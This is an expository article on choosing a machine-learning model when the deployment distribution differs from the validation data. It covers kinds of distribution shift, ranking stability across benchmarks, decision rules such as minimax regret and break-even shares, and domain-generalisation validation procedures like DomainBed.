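# Choosing a model when the deployment distribution is unknown

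## The selection problem and why a validation score can mislead

Model selection is the stage at which a developer picks one of several trained models to deploy. The candidates may differ in architecture, in training settings, or only in when training stopped. The developer usually keeps part of the labelled data out of training, runs every candidate on this validation data, and picks the one with the lowest error. Any procedure that uses measurements to choose a model is a selection rule.

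Choosing the model with the highest validation score works well if the inputs in deployment resemble the validation data. Often they don't, or nobody knows whether they will. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's records, or a company may release a chatbot to the public without having seen the questions people will ask. In both cases the developer has labelled examples from one distribution, the source, but has to choose a model for another, the target or deployment distribution. The model that scores highest on the source may not be the best one for the target.

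### Source risk and target risk

Write P for the source distribution, meaning the mix of inputs x and correct labels y from which the available data came, and Q for the deployment distribution. A loss function scores each prediction f(x) against the correct label; for classification, the simplest one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A candidate's risk on P is its expected loss there:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

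The average loss on the validation data estimates R_P(f), which is the error rate under the 0-or-1 loss. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can support, gives three conditions for this estimate to be accurate: the model is independent of the evaluation data, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Selection slightly violates the first condition, because the winner won partly by luck on these examples, so its score is slightly better than its true performance. Sample size is rarely the problem, since ten thousand examples are enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point.

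The developer wants the candidate with the lowest R_Q(f), but the validation average contains no information about Q. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe validation as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract doesn't cover deployment on a different distribution. More source data makes the estimate of R_P(f) more precise but doesn't change the gap between R_P(f) and R_Q(f).

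In a hypothetical example, candidate A errs on 2% of routine inputs and 20% of unusual ones, while candidate B errs on 5% and 8%. If 90% of the validation data is routine, A has the lower validation error, at 3.8% versus 5.3%. But if half of the deployment inputs are unusual, A errs on 11% of them and B on 6.5%. A developer who chose A for its validation score would then have an error rate 4.5 percentage points higher than with B. This difference is A's regret on that deployment distribution, which is the gap between its risk and that of the best available candidate. B becomes the better choice once unusual inputs make up more than a fifth of deployment inputs.

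Such gaps occur in medicine. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, trained prediction models on one American hospital's intensive-care records and estimated their error at three hospitals with different patients. For a blood marker of heart strain, the error at the original hospital was well below the estimates for two of the three. The error at these hospitals could only be estimated because many patients never had the relevant test.

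### How deployment can differ from the source

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and each standard kind of shift corresponds to a change in one of these factors.

Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). For example, a plant-identification app trained on summer photographs starts to receive winter ones, where an oak has no leaves but the correct label is still "oak". Label shift changes P(y) but not P(x|y). During an influenza epidemic, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. Concept shift changes P(y|x). If a flat with the same description sells for more than it did three years ago, a price model that ignores the date predicts the wrong price.

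The mix of domains often changes, where a domain is an identifiable part of the data, such as one hospital or one group of users. For example, a translation service that began with tourists might gain law firms as customers, and their share might grow from a tenth to a half while each group writes as it always did. The target risk is then a weighted average of the risks on the domains, R_Q(f) = w_1 R_1(f) + … + w_k R_k(f), where the weights are the domains' shares of deployment. The example of candidates A and B had this form.

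These categories overlap, and which one applies can depend on what the developer recorded. If the input reveals the domain and the labelling rule is the same everywhere, a change in the mix of domains is a covariate shift. If the input does not reveal the domain and the same input has different labels in different domains, that change appears as a concept shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that concept shift is common in tabular data and links this to variables missing from the table. If a missing column affects the correct answer, a change in who the customers are can change how the recorded columns relate to that answer.

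### Candidates that tie on validation

D'Amour and colleagues showed that two candidates with the same validation score can fail in different ways, even when they come from the same training procedure. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good validation performance, and they tested for this by repeating the training while changing only small arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

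D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so their validation scores gave no reasonable basis for choosing among them. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Validation accuracy did not reliably predict which copies did better on these images. Similarly, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The researchers also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, which performed almost equally well on British patients. The predictors' ranking on British patients barely matched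 their ranking on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.135.

More recent work finds the same pattern in language-model architectures. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on synthetic statements about the positions of cities. They then trained each model further on a new geometric task, using examples that combined cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on combinations across the two groups. The pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy across the groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as a random draw would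 give. Accuracy on within-group examples was also little help, since models that never generalised fitted those examples as well as models that did.

The task is artificial, and the spread is not always so wide. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of real language models with up to 410 million parameters and found them highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. Even the ResNet-50 copies differed only slightly on a set of photographs of everyday objects in odd positions and settings, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. How much models with equal validation scores differ after a shift therefore depends on the shift, and the scores can't be used to predict when the difference will be large.

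### Estimating an error and ranking candidates

A developer may want to know how often a candidate will fail in use, for instance to decide whether any of the candidates is good enough to release. That requires R_Q(f) itself. Choosing between f and g is a lighter demand, because only the sign of R_Q(f) − R_Q(g) matters. If deployment raises every candidate's error by the same amount c, then

(R_P(f) + c) − (R_P(g) + c) = R_P(f) − R_P(g),

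and the source ranking is right although every source estimate is wrong by c. The increases need not even be equal. Any relation between source and target error that preserves order will do.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old (new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 points). The model that ranked first on the original test set came third on the new one, but its accuracy of 72.2% equalled the new leader's to one decimal place, so a developer who had picked it would have lost almost no accuracy.

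In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it. The main architectures of the ImageNet years ranked in the same order on both datasets. Because they trained each architecture from scratch on the new data, the result supports choosing an architecture on one dataset and retraining it on another. It does not give the same support for choosing among models that are already trained.

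On two language tasks, *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that the make-up of the data affected models' rankings less than their absolute scores. Evidence on language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, is more mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a 149-team challenge in which public and private rankings on the planning track correlated, although private scores averaged 11.3 points lower. It also cites a comparison across six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives reasons to expect language-model rankings to be less stable than rankings were in the ImageNet period. Language models have seen unknown amounts of material resembling the test, and adding a weak model to a benchmark that merges many tasks into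 one ranking can change the order of the leaders.

Rankings of finished models can also fail to carry over to new data. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 image models on pictures from a swallowable camera at a Norwegian hospital and tested them on collections from Germany and Delhi. The Norwegian ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking and 0.19 with the Delhi ranking. The model that ranked first on the Norwegian data also ranked first on the German data, but it ranked fifth on the Delhi data, where the best model was one that had ranked seventh on the Norwegian data. These correlations are rough because there were only 11 models, and even the rankings on two halves of the Norwegian data had a correlation of only 0.57. But a developer with only the Norwegian scores could not have known whether the ranking would hold up better on the German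 data or the Delhi data.

The spread of the candidates probably explains part of the contrast. The ImageNet models scored from 21% to 83% on the original test, and differences that large persist through considerable changes in the data. Models on a final shortlist are usually within a point or two of each other, so a small change in the data can reorder them.

The cancellation also depends on the measure. Only inputs where two classifiers disagree can make their accuracies differ, so labels for those inputs are enough to determine which is more accurate. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) points out that these labels are not enough for F1, a common score for detecting a rare class. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. Suppose g flags ten items that f does not, and four of them are true cases. On these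 items f makes four mistakes and g makes six, so f is more accurate. If the two also share 2 correct detections and no errors, g has the higher F1, 0.67 to 0.50. If they share 100 correct detections instead, f has the higher F1, 0.98 to 0.97. The F1 ranking therefore also depends on the labels for inputs where the classifiers agree.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot settle the question

Suppose the developer has a large sample of deployment inputs without their labels. In a two-class problem, if candidate f has error e on one target, it has error 1 − e on a second target with the same inputs and every label reversed. The developer's data are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those data can estimate f's error correctly on both targets. Reversing the labels also reverses the ranking of the candidates, so the same problem applies to choosing among them.

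The same problem arises under ordinary shifts, which are more plausible than a reversal of every label. For example, suppose half of all source messages are spam, and 80% of spam contains a link, as does 20% of legitimate mail. Candidate A flags messages with links and misclassifies 20% of source messages. Candidate B flags everything and misclassifies 50%. In deployment, 74% of messages contain a link. Under covariate shift, a message with a link still has an 80% chance of being spam, so A's error stays at 20% and B's falls to about 36%. Under label shift, the higher share of links implies that 90% of messages are now spam, so A's error is still 20% but B's falls to 10%. The developer should deploy A under covariate shift and B under label shift, but sees the same source data and deployment inputs in both cases.

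*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, source data and unlabelled target inputs determine target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift fix P(y|x), the distribution of labels given inputs, in the target. This holds even when the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are known exactly, so a larger sample does not help. It follows that no single method works for every kind of shift, and that each method relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its users state it. Statistical tests can help to check some of these assumptions. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in inputs, in labels, and in each given the other, but testing directly for a change in P(y|x) requires labels from the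 target.

### What the developer may know about deployment

How much has to rest on assumption depends on what the developer knows, and five situations are common.

Without target data, the developer has only the source scores and an opinion about how well they predict target performance. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, conclude from earlier studies that validation data from a different distribution are not, in general, a reliable basis for choosing a model. Source accuracy sometimes tracks target accuracy closely, but the two can also be unrelated or move in opposite directions.

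The developer may instead have a guess about the mix of domains, for instance that between a third and a half of users will write in Spanish. If each domain looks the same in deployment as in the source data, the guess gives a range for R_Q(f). How much the guess helps depends on how bounded the use is. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accepts that a bounded workflow may allow a defensible model of the inputs, but argues that open-ended conversation with a language model does not, because later inputs depend on users' choices, the interface and the model's own replies.

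A developer who has unlabelled inputs from deployment doesn't have to guess what those inputs will look like. The developer can reweight the source examples to resemble them, or estimate each candidate model's accuracy from its confidence on them. Both methods still require some assumption about the labels.

A few labels from the target distribution help most, because they give direct evidence about P(y|x). Choosing between models also takes fewer labels than measuring one model's performance, because errors the models share cancel out in the comparison. Across 26 selection tasks, Kay and colleagues found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 well-chosen labels more than half the time.

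A developer replacing a deployed model has real inputs from its traffic, and sometimes real outcomes. But the earlier system influenced which outcomes were recorded. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approved them, and the intensive-care records that Ulichney and Coston used contain a test result only where a clinician ordered the test. Treating such records as a random sample of deployment cases brings back the original mismatch between validation and deployment data, this time because of the earlier system's decisions.

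## Writing down the guess about deployment and choosing a decision rule

A developer has to put a guess about deployment into numbers before using it to choose a model. Even a developer who writes nothing down makes a guess, because anyone who averages errors over the validation set is assuming that deployment will have the same mix of inputs. To make the guess explicit, the developer lists the domains where the model may be used, measures every candidate's error on each one, and states what share of deployment each domain may have. A decision rule then uses these errors and shares to choose a model, and different rules can lead to different choices.

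### Listing domains and measuring the candidates

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, treat the target distribution as a mixture of known domains with unknown shares. In speech recognition, for instance, each group of speakers is a domain, and the product's future users are some mixture of the groups. The paper uses this set-up to combine several predictors into one, but it also works for choosing among finished models.

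A useful list of domains separates inputs where the gaps between candidates differ. Dividing messages by language may help, since the candidates may rank differently from one language to another, but dividing them by weekday adds nothing if the gaps are the same every day. The list should also include domains that are rare today but likely under the product plan, even if the developer has to collect new labelled examples for them.

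Suppose a company is choosing a model to send customers' messages to the right department. It expects messages from existing customers and from business clients, and it may launch in a new market where people write in another language. Its three candidates have these error rates:

| Candidate | Existing customers | Business clients | New market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 7% | 9% | 16% |
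| C | 12% | 12% | 13% |

These figures are estimates, and the rarest domain usually has the fewest examples. With 100 labelled messages from the new market, A's 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. This is precise enough to suggest that A is worse there than B, but not to tell B from C. With 1,000 messages, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

### Where the weights come from

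For a new product, the product plan is often the only source of weights. Plans usually count customers, but the error rate depends on messages, so a small group that sends many messages needs a larger weight than its headcount suggests. Suppose the company's plan implies that 80% of messages will come from existing customers, 15% from business clients and 5% from the new market.

If an earlier version of the product is already in use, the company can measure the shares directly from its logs. Where such data is available, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends re-averaging a benchmark's subject scores, weighted by shares estimated from usage logs or product telemetry. But logs contain no messages from people the product has not yet reached, so the company would still have to guess the new market's share.

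Published usage studies can help to fill such gaps, although the mix differs greatly between products. Coding was the largest use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, at 35% in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* in the newsletter forklightning. The two figures have different dates and count different things, but an eightfold gap is a reason not to borrow one product's mix for another. A study may also leave out part of a product's use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and so, by its own account, understates use at work and in education.

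The share of each use also changes over time. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises a study in which writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Some changes are much faster. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal conversations made up about 35% of use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled traffic only in mid-April would give tax questions far too much weight for the rest of the year.

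A range therefore usually represents the developer's uncertainty better than a single figure. The developer can ask people who know the product for the lowest and highest share they would find believable, and for the events that would produce each. In the example, a delayed launch might leave the new market with no messages at all, while a successful launch with a large local partner might bring it to 30%. Asking people before they hear one another's figures shows how much they disagree. The developer can also check the range against past swings in the logs, and should have a reason for any range narrower than last year's variation. Finally, the ranges must allow shares that sum to 100%. If business clients stay at 15% and the new market lies between 0 and 30%, existing customers must lie between 55% and 85%.

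It also helps to name the change that would do the most harm. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, does this for field experiments, where a researcher chooses where to test a policy. The researcher specifies a threat, for example that the schools in a study are richer than those that will later adopt the policy, and protects the study against a shift in that direction. For the company, the equivalent threat is a larger new market.

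With no information about the shares, the company could weight its domains equally, but the result would depend on how it divides them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue for equal weights in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If one model beats another by some average amount over a scale of difficulty, but nobody knows at which difficulties the advantage lies, only equal weighting is certain to preserve that average advantage. Under any other weighting, the advantage may fall where the weight is low. The argument takes the scale as given, however, and domains have no natural scale. With equal weights on the company's three domains, B has the lowest average error, at 10.7%. If the company splits existing customers into six product lines with identical errors and weights the resulting eight domains equally, A has the lowest, at 8.0% to B's 8.4%.

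Another approach is to learn the weights from people's choices between models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reweights benchmark questions so that their ranking of models agrees with preference data, and the learned weights also rank new models successfully. In a test with physics as the target, several geometry questions received weights near zero, even though geometry seems closely related to physics. Similarity of subject is therefore an unreliable guide to which questions matter for a given use.

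### Three decision rules

Write R_k(f) for the error of candidate f on domain k. The first rule is to choose the candidate with the lowest expected error under the stated weights:

minimise over f: w_1 R_1(f) + … + w_k R_k(f).

The plan's weights give A an average error rate of 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.2%. B's is 7.75% and C's is 12.05%, so the company deploys A. If the weights are right, A makes the fewest mistakes in total. The standard objection is that people may have little basis for the precise weights the rule requires. The average also doesn't show that A misdirects 30% of messages in the new market. If mistakes there cost more than elsewhere, the company can replace error rates with costs, but it then has to estimate those too.

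The second rule, often called minimax, is to choose the candidate whose worst error is lowest:

minimise over f: the largest of R_1(f), …, R_k(f).

The worst errors are 30% for A, 16% for B and 13% for C, so the company deploys C. Bouyamourn traces minimax criteria for statistical decisions to Abraham Wald's work in 1950. The rule needs no weights, and it guarantees that C's error will not exceed 13% under any mix of the three domains. But C makes three times as many mistakes as A on existing customers, and nearly twice as many overall if the plan turns out to be right. Adding one implausible but difficult domain to the list can also change which model the rule selects.

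When a domain is difficult partly because its outcomes are random, the worst-case rule may accept a much higher loss on other domains for a small improvement on that one. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show this with two candidates. One always predicts 0.3, the other always predicts 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. On one distribution the outcome is always 0.1. On the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best prediction, 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.25. The candidate 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 on the predictable distribution and 0.29 on the random one, while the candidate 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-case rule selects 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 on the random distribution but raises it by 0.21 on the predictable one.

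The third rule, minimax regret, removes the part of the difficulty that all the candidates share. It chooses the candidate whose largest regret is lowest:

minimise over f: the largest, over domains k, of R_k(f) − min_g R_k(g),

where g runs over all the candidates. In Agarwal and Zhang's example it selects 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03. In the company's case the best errors on the three domains are 4%, 9% and 13%. B's regrets are therefore 3, 0 and 3 points, while A's reach 17 in the new market and C's reach 8 on existing customers. The company deploys B.

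| Candidate | Expected error (80/15/5) | Worst error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6.2%** | 30% | 17 points |
| B | 7.75% | 16% | **3 points** |
| C | 12.05% | **13%** | 8 points |

The regret rule is appealing because the developer's choice will never be far from the best available one. Bouyamourn describes minimax regret as the relevant criterion in treatment choice, the problem of deciding which treatment a population should receive. But a model can have low regret and high error. If every candidate fails badly on some domain, all of them have small regrets there, and the rule doesn't reveal that none is good enough to release.

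The classic objection to minimax regret is that a candidate nobody would deploy can change which of two others the rule selects. In a second example from Agarwal and Zhang, three candidates have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one distribution, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5, so the regret rule selects the second candidate. The worst-case rule selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. The third is almost as good as the second on the first distribution and far better on the other. The regret rule rejects it only because regret on the first distribution is measured against the first candidate's loss of 0. Without the first candidate, the third would have almost no regret on either distribution, and the regret rule would select it.

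Decision theorists call this a dependence on irrelevant alternatives, and it can easily occur in practice. If the company adds a specialist model with errors of 25%, 25% and 2%, the choice under the regret rule changes from B to C, even though the specialist itself is not chosen. Developers who use regret should therefore first remove every candidate they could not deploy, for instance because it is too slow or too expensive.

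### The break-even share

Before arguing about rules, the company can ask how far its guess would have to be wrong to change the choice. Keep business clients at 15% of messages, let t be the new market's share, and give the rest to existing customers. The expected errors, in per cent, are then

A: 4.9 + 26t  B: 7.3 + 9t  C: 12 + t.

A and B have the same expected error when 17t = 2.4, so the break-even share is about 14%. The company should deploy the model with the lowest expected error, which is A below 14%, B between 14% and about 59%, and C above that.

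The break-even share is often more useful than a point guess because people don't have to estimate the deployment share as precisely. They may be unable to say whether the new market will bring 3% or 10% of messages, but they don't need to settle this, because both figures lead to A. The company needs to know only whether the share will exceed 14%, nearly three times the plan's figure. After the release, it can monitor the share and reconsider the choice if the share approaches 14%. A brief spike past 14% would matter little, because the expected error over a year depends on the average share.

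The threshold can also be read as A's lead divided by the rate at which it shrinks. Under the plan's weights, A leads B by 1.55 points, and the lead shrinks by 0.17 points for each percentage point of messages that moves from existing customers to the new market. A therefore stays ahead until about nine percentage points have moved. Sun and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for tasks that vary in difficulty. Their bound is the distance between the benchmark's and the target's difficulty distributions, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. If one model's lead under the target distribution exceeds this bound, the two models rank in the same order on the benchmark as on the target.

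The same arithmetic applies to inputs that no listed domain covers. If 5% of messages are of some unforeseen kind, A keeps its lead unless it does about 29 points worse than B on them. That gap is large, but A is already 14 points worse than B in the new market, so the company can't dismiss the possibility if the unforeseen messages are likely to be unusual.

A break-even share is uncertain because it is calculated from estimated error rates. If A's true error in the new market is 25% rather than 30%, the threshold rises to 20%. If it is 35%, the threshold falls to about 11%. With only 100 labelled messages from the new market, the estimate could well be off by five points. If the sales forecast put the share at 12%, that would be too close to the threshold to settle the choice, and labelling more messages from that market would help the company more than refining the forecast.

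When the company has a range for the new market's share of messages, it can apply the worst-case rule to that range instead of to the separate domains. Suppose the share is between 0 and 30%. All three candidates do worst at 30%, where the expected errors are 12.7% for A, 10.0% for B and 12.3% for C, so the company deploys B. Applying the rule to the separate domains selected C because that includes the case where all messages come from the new market, which the range excludes.

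Expected error is linear in the weights, so it is always highest at an extreme of the permitted range. When several weights have ranges, the developer needs to check only the corners, which are the most extreme combinations of weights that sum to 1. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that simulate scenes involving hands, uses this method. It allows each of six category weights to vary between 1/12 and 1/4, which gives 20 corners, each with three categories at the upper limit and three at the lower. The leading model stayed first throughout the range, but several comparisons between mid-ranked models depended on the weights.

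The choice of range can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the upper limit for the new market is 20%, the worst-case rule still selects B, whose worst case is 9.1% against 10.1% for A. The regret rule selects A, whose largest regret is 1.0 point against 2.4 for B. The worst-case rule depends here only on the upper end of the range. The regret rule compares A's regret at the upper end with B's at the lower end. With two candidates and one uncertain share, this amounts to choosing the model that is better at the midpoint. The midpoint of 0 to 30% is 15%, just above the break-even share, so over that range the regret rule selects B by a narrow margin. A manager who raises the upper limit as a precaution may therefore change which model is selected without noticing.

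### How much the weights change rankings of language models

Public rankings of language models implicitly weight each kind of task, often by how many questions were available. *Dual Exam* (2026) compares ten AI agents on 1,088 items in four areas. Counting each item equally gives physical tasks 48% of the score and scientific tasks 10%. If each area counts for 25% instead, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves from sixth to second. GPT 6 Astra leads by more than nine points under both weightings. Second and sixth place were only 2.4 points apart in the original ranking, so a moderate change in weights was enough to change the order.

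Differences between kinds of prompts can be larger still. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. The correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking for a single category of prompt exceeded 0.93 for server and storage questions but was 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing and analysis, although none was in the overall top 20. The model minimax-m1 was first in mathematics but 19th overall, so a company choosing a mathematics tutor from the overall ranking would probably not have tested it.

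*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) comes closest to the company's problem, because it states a deployment mix and then selects a model for it. It labels questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, so a developer can assemble a test for a particular use. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. For an English legal chatbot, the tailored test put a different model first than a general test did. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two models kept their places, and only lower ranks changed. Pairs of models with similar overall accuracy had a median gap of 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within subjects, so overall scores gave little indication of such differences.

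Other studies found stable rankings. In *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, the top four of seven models and the last one kept their places under three weightings. *BankerToolBench* (2026), on investment-banking work, also found fairly stable rankings. But both varied the weight of the criteria for judging the work, such as reliability, and kept the work the same, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when users bring different tasks. *NFTBench* (2026) varied the tasks by removing one of 41 groups at a time, and no model moved by more than two ranks. That is a small change, though, compared with launching a product in a new market. In *SQBench* (2026), which tests agents on workplace tasks, the same configuration stayed first under larger changes in the weights of three groups of tasks, but giving all 220 tasks equal weight replaced two of the top ten.

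These results are consistent with each other if the leaders are strong in nearly every domain. A candidate that is best in every domain wins under any weights and all three decision rules, so the developer should check for one before estimating shares. GPT 6 Astra comes close in *Dual Exam*, where it leads nine of 15 categories. Weights matter when the candidates are close overall but have different strengths, as models on a shortlist often do.

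Some apparent changes in rank are only noise. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of the same voting website and found that these rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. Users do want different things, but each casts few votes, and the result depends heavily on the method. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared ten models and found wide confidence intervals for the ranks of most of them. Dividing the test data more finely to match deployment leaves fewer examples in each domain, which makes it harder to tell real differences between candidates from chance.

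## Selecting with source data alone: pooled and held-out-domain validation

Sometimes a developer has labelled data from several domains but none from the domain where the model will be used. For example, a hospital group may have records from three hospitals and need a model for a fourth that has shared none. The previous section's break-even calculation does not apply here because it requires each candidate's error on every domain the model will serve. The developer has to predict how well each candidate will do at the fourth hospital from its results at the other three. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation.

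### Three selection procedures

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three procedures. Suppose the hospital group wants to compare 20 configurations, each a different set of training settings.

In pooled validation, the developer:

1. sets aside part of each hospital's records, for instance a fifth;
2. trains one model per configuration on the remaining records from all three hospitals;
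3. combines the records set aside into one validation set and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on it.

Pooled validation takes 20 training runs. It measures how well each model does on new patients from the three source hospitals, so using it to choose a model assumes that the fourth hospital resembles those three. A hospital that supplies most of the records dominates the score, unless the developer computes each hospital's accuracy separately and averages the three.

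In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer:

1. leaves out one hospital, trains a model with each configuration on the other two, and measures its accuracy on the hospital left out;
2. repeats this for the other two hospitals and averages each configuration's three accuracies;
3. chooses the configuration with the highest average and trains it again on all three hospitals.

This takes 61 runs, or nk + 1 for n configurations and k domains. Every score comes from a hospital that the model has not seen, as in deployment. If all four hospitals are like random draws from one population, the average score is a fair estimate for the fourth, but a rough one because it rests on only three draws. The tested models have also trained on two hospitals instead of three, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three. The procedure compares configurations rather than finished models,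 so a developer choosing among models already trained on all three hospitals can't use it without retraining them.

In oracle selection, the developer chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. This takes 20 runs, but it requires data that the developer lacks. Researchers use it to estimate how much a better selection rule could gain.

### DomainBed

Before 2020, papers on domain generalisation used different datasets and networks, and some did not explain how the settings were chosen. Researchers may have tuned some methods on the test data, which a developer could not do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed from seven image-classification datasets, each with several domains. In one, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and in another they are wildlife cameras in different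 places. The first version compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, with eight methods designed for new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random configurations for each method and held-out test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. With pooled validation, it averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while the other eight methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 covered fourteen algorithms, and none beat ordinary training by more than one point. They did not conclude that the earlier methods were useless, since their ordinary training used a larger network and more varied training images than most earlier work, and the specialised methods might also benefit from further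 tuning.

The selection procedure made more difference than the training method. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary training under each procedure, with and without Colored MNIST. In this artificial dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit helps to predict its label, but the relation between the two changes from domain to domain.

| Selection procedure | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
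|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Pooled validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points overall, but by only 0.8 points without Colored MNIST, so the evidence against leave-one-domain-out validation is weaker on realistic images than in the overall averages. Oracle selection beat pooled validation by one to two points on average, and by 5.5 points on the wildlife-camera images.

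Colored MNIST also shows why a training method needs a selection rule. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the specialised methods, looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain. With oracle selection it reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST, against 58.5% for ordinary training. With pooled validation it reached 51.8%, against 52.0%. Pooled validation therefore did not select the configurations that did much better on the target, probably because models that use colour score higher on the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) reanalysed models from DomainBed and concluded that the selection strategy matters at least as much as the mechanism a method uses to limit a model's complexity.

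*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a newer benchmark, found a similar gap between pooled and oracle selection. It compared 16 methods for recognising people's activities from wearable sensors, testing them on new people, new sensor positions, new datasets and later times. Each method needed 240 training runs per task, covering 20 configurations, three repetitions and four test domains. Oracle selection beat pooled validation by nearly two points, although the methods ranked in much the same order under both. No method was best on every task, and the one that ranked first with one network architecture ranked 14th with another.

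DomainBed's accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers usually start from models pretrained on very large web collections. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that such pretraining has greatly improved benchmark results, but it is unclear whether newer training methods have contributed. Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which domains are new to a model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem does not address pretrained weights. If the pretraining data included thousands of cartoons, then cartoons are not new to the model, even if the developer left them out of later training.

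### Accuracy on the line

Pooled validation often works because source and target accuracy tend to rise together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on source data and on shifted data. They transformed the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the transformed accuracies lay close to a straight line:

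Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

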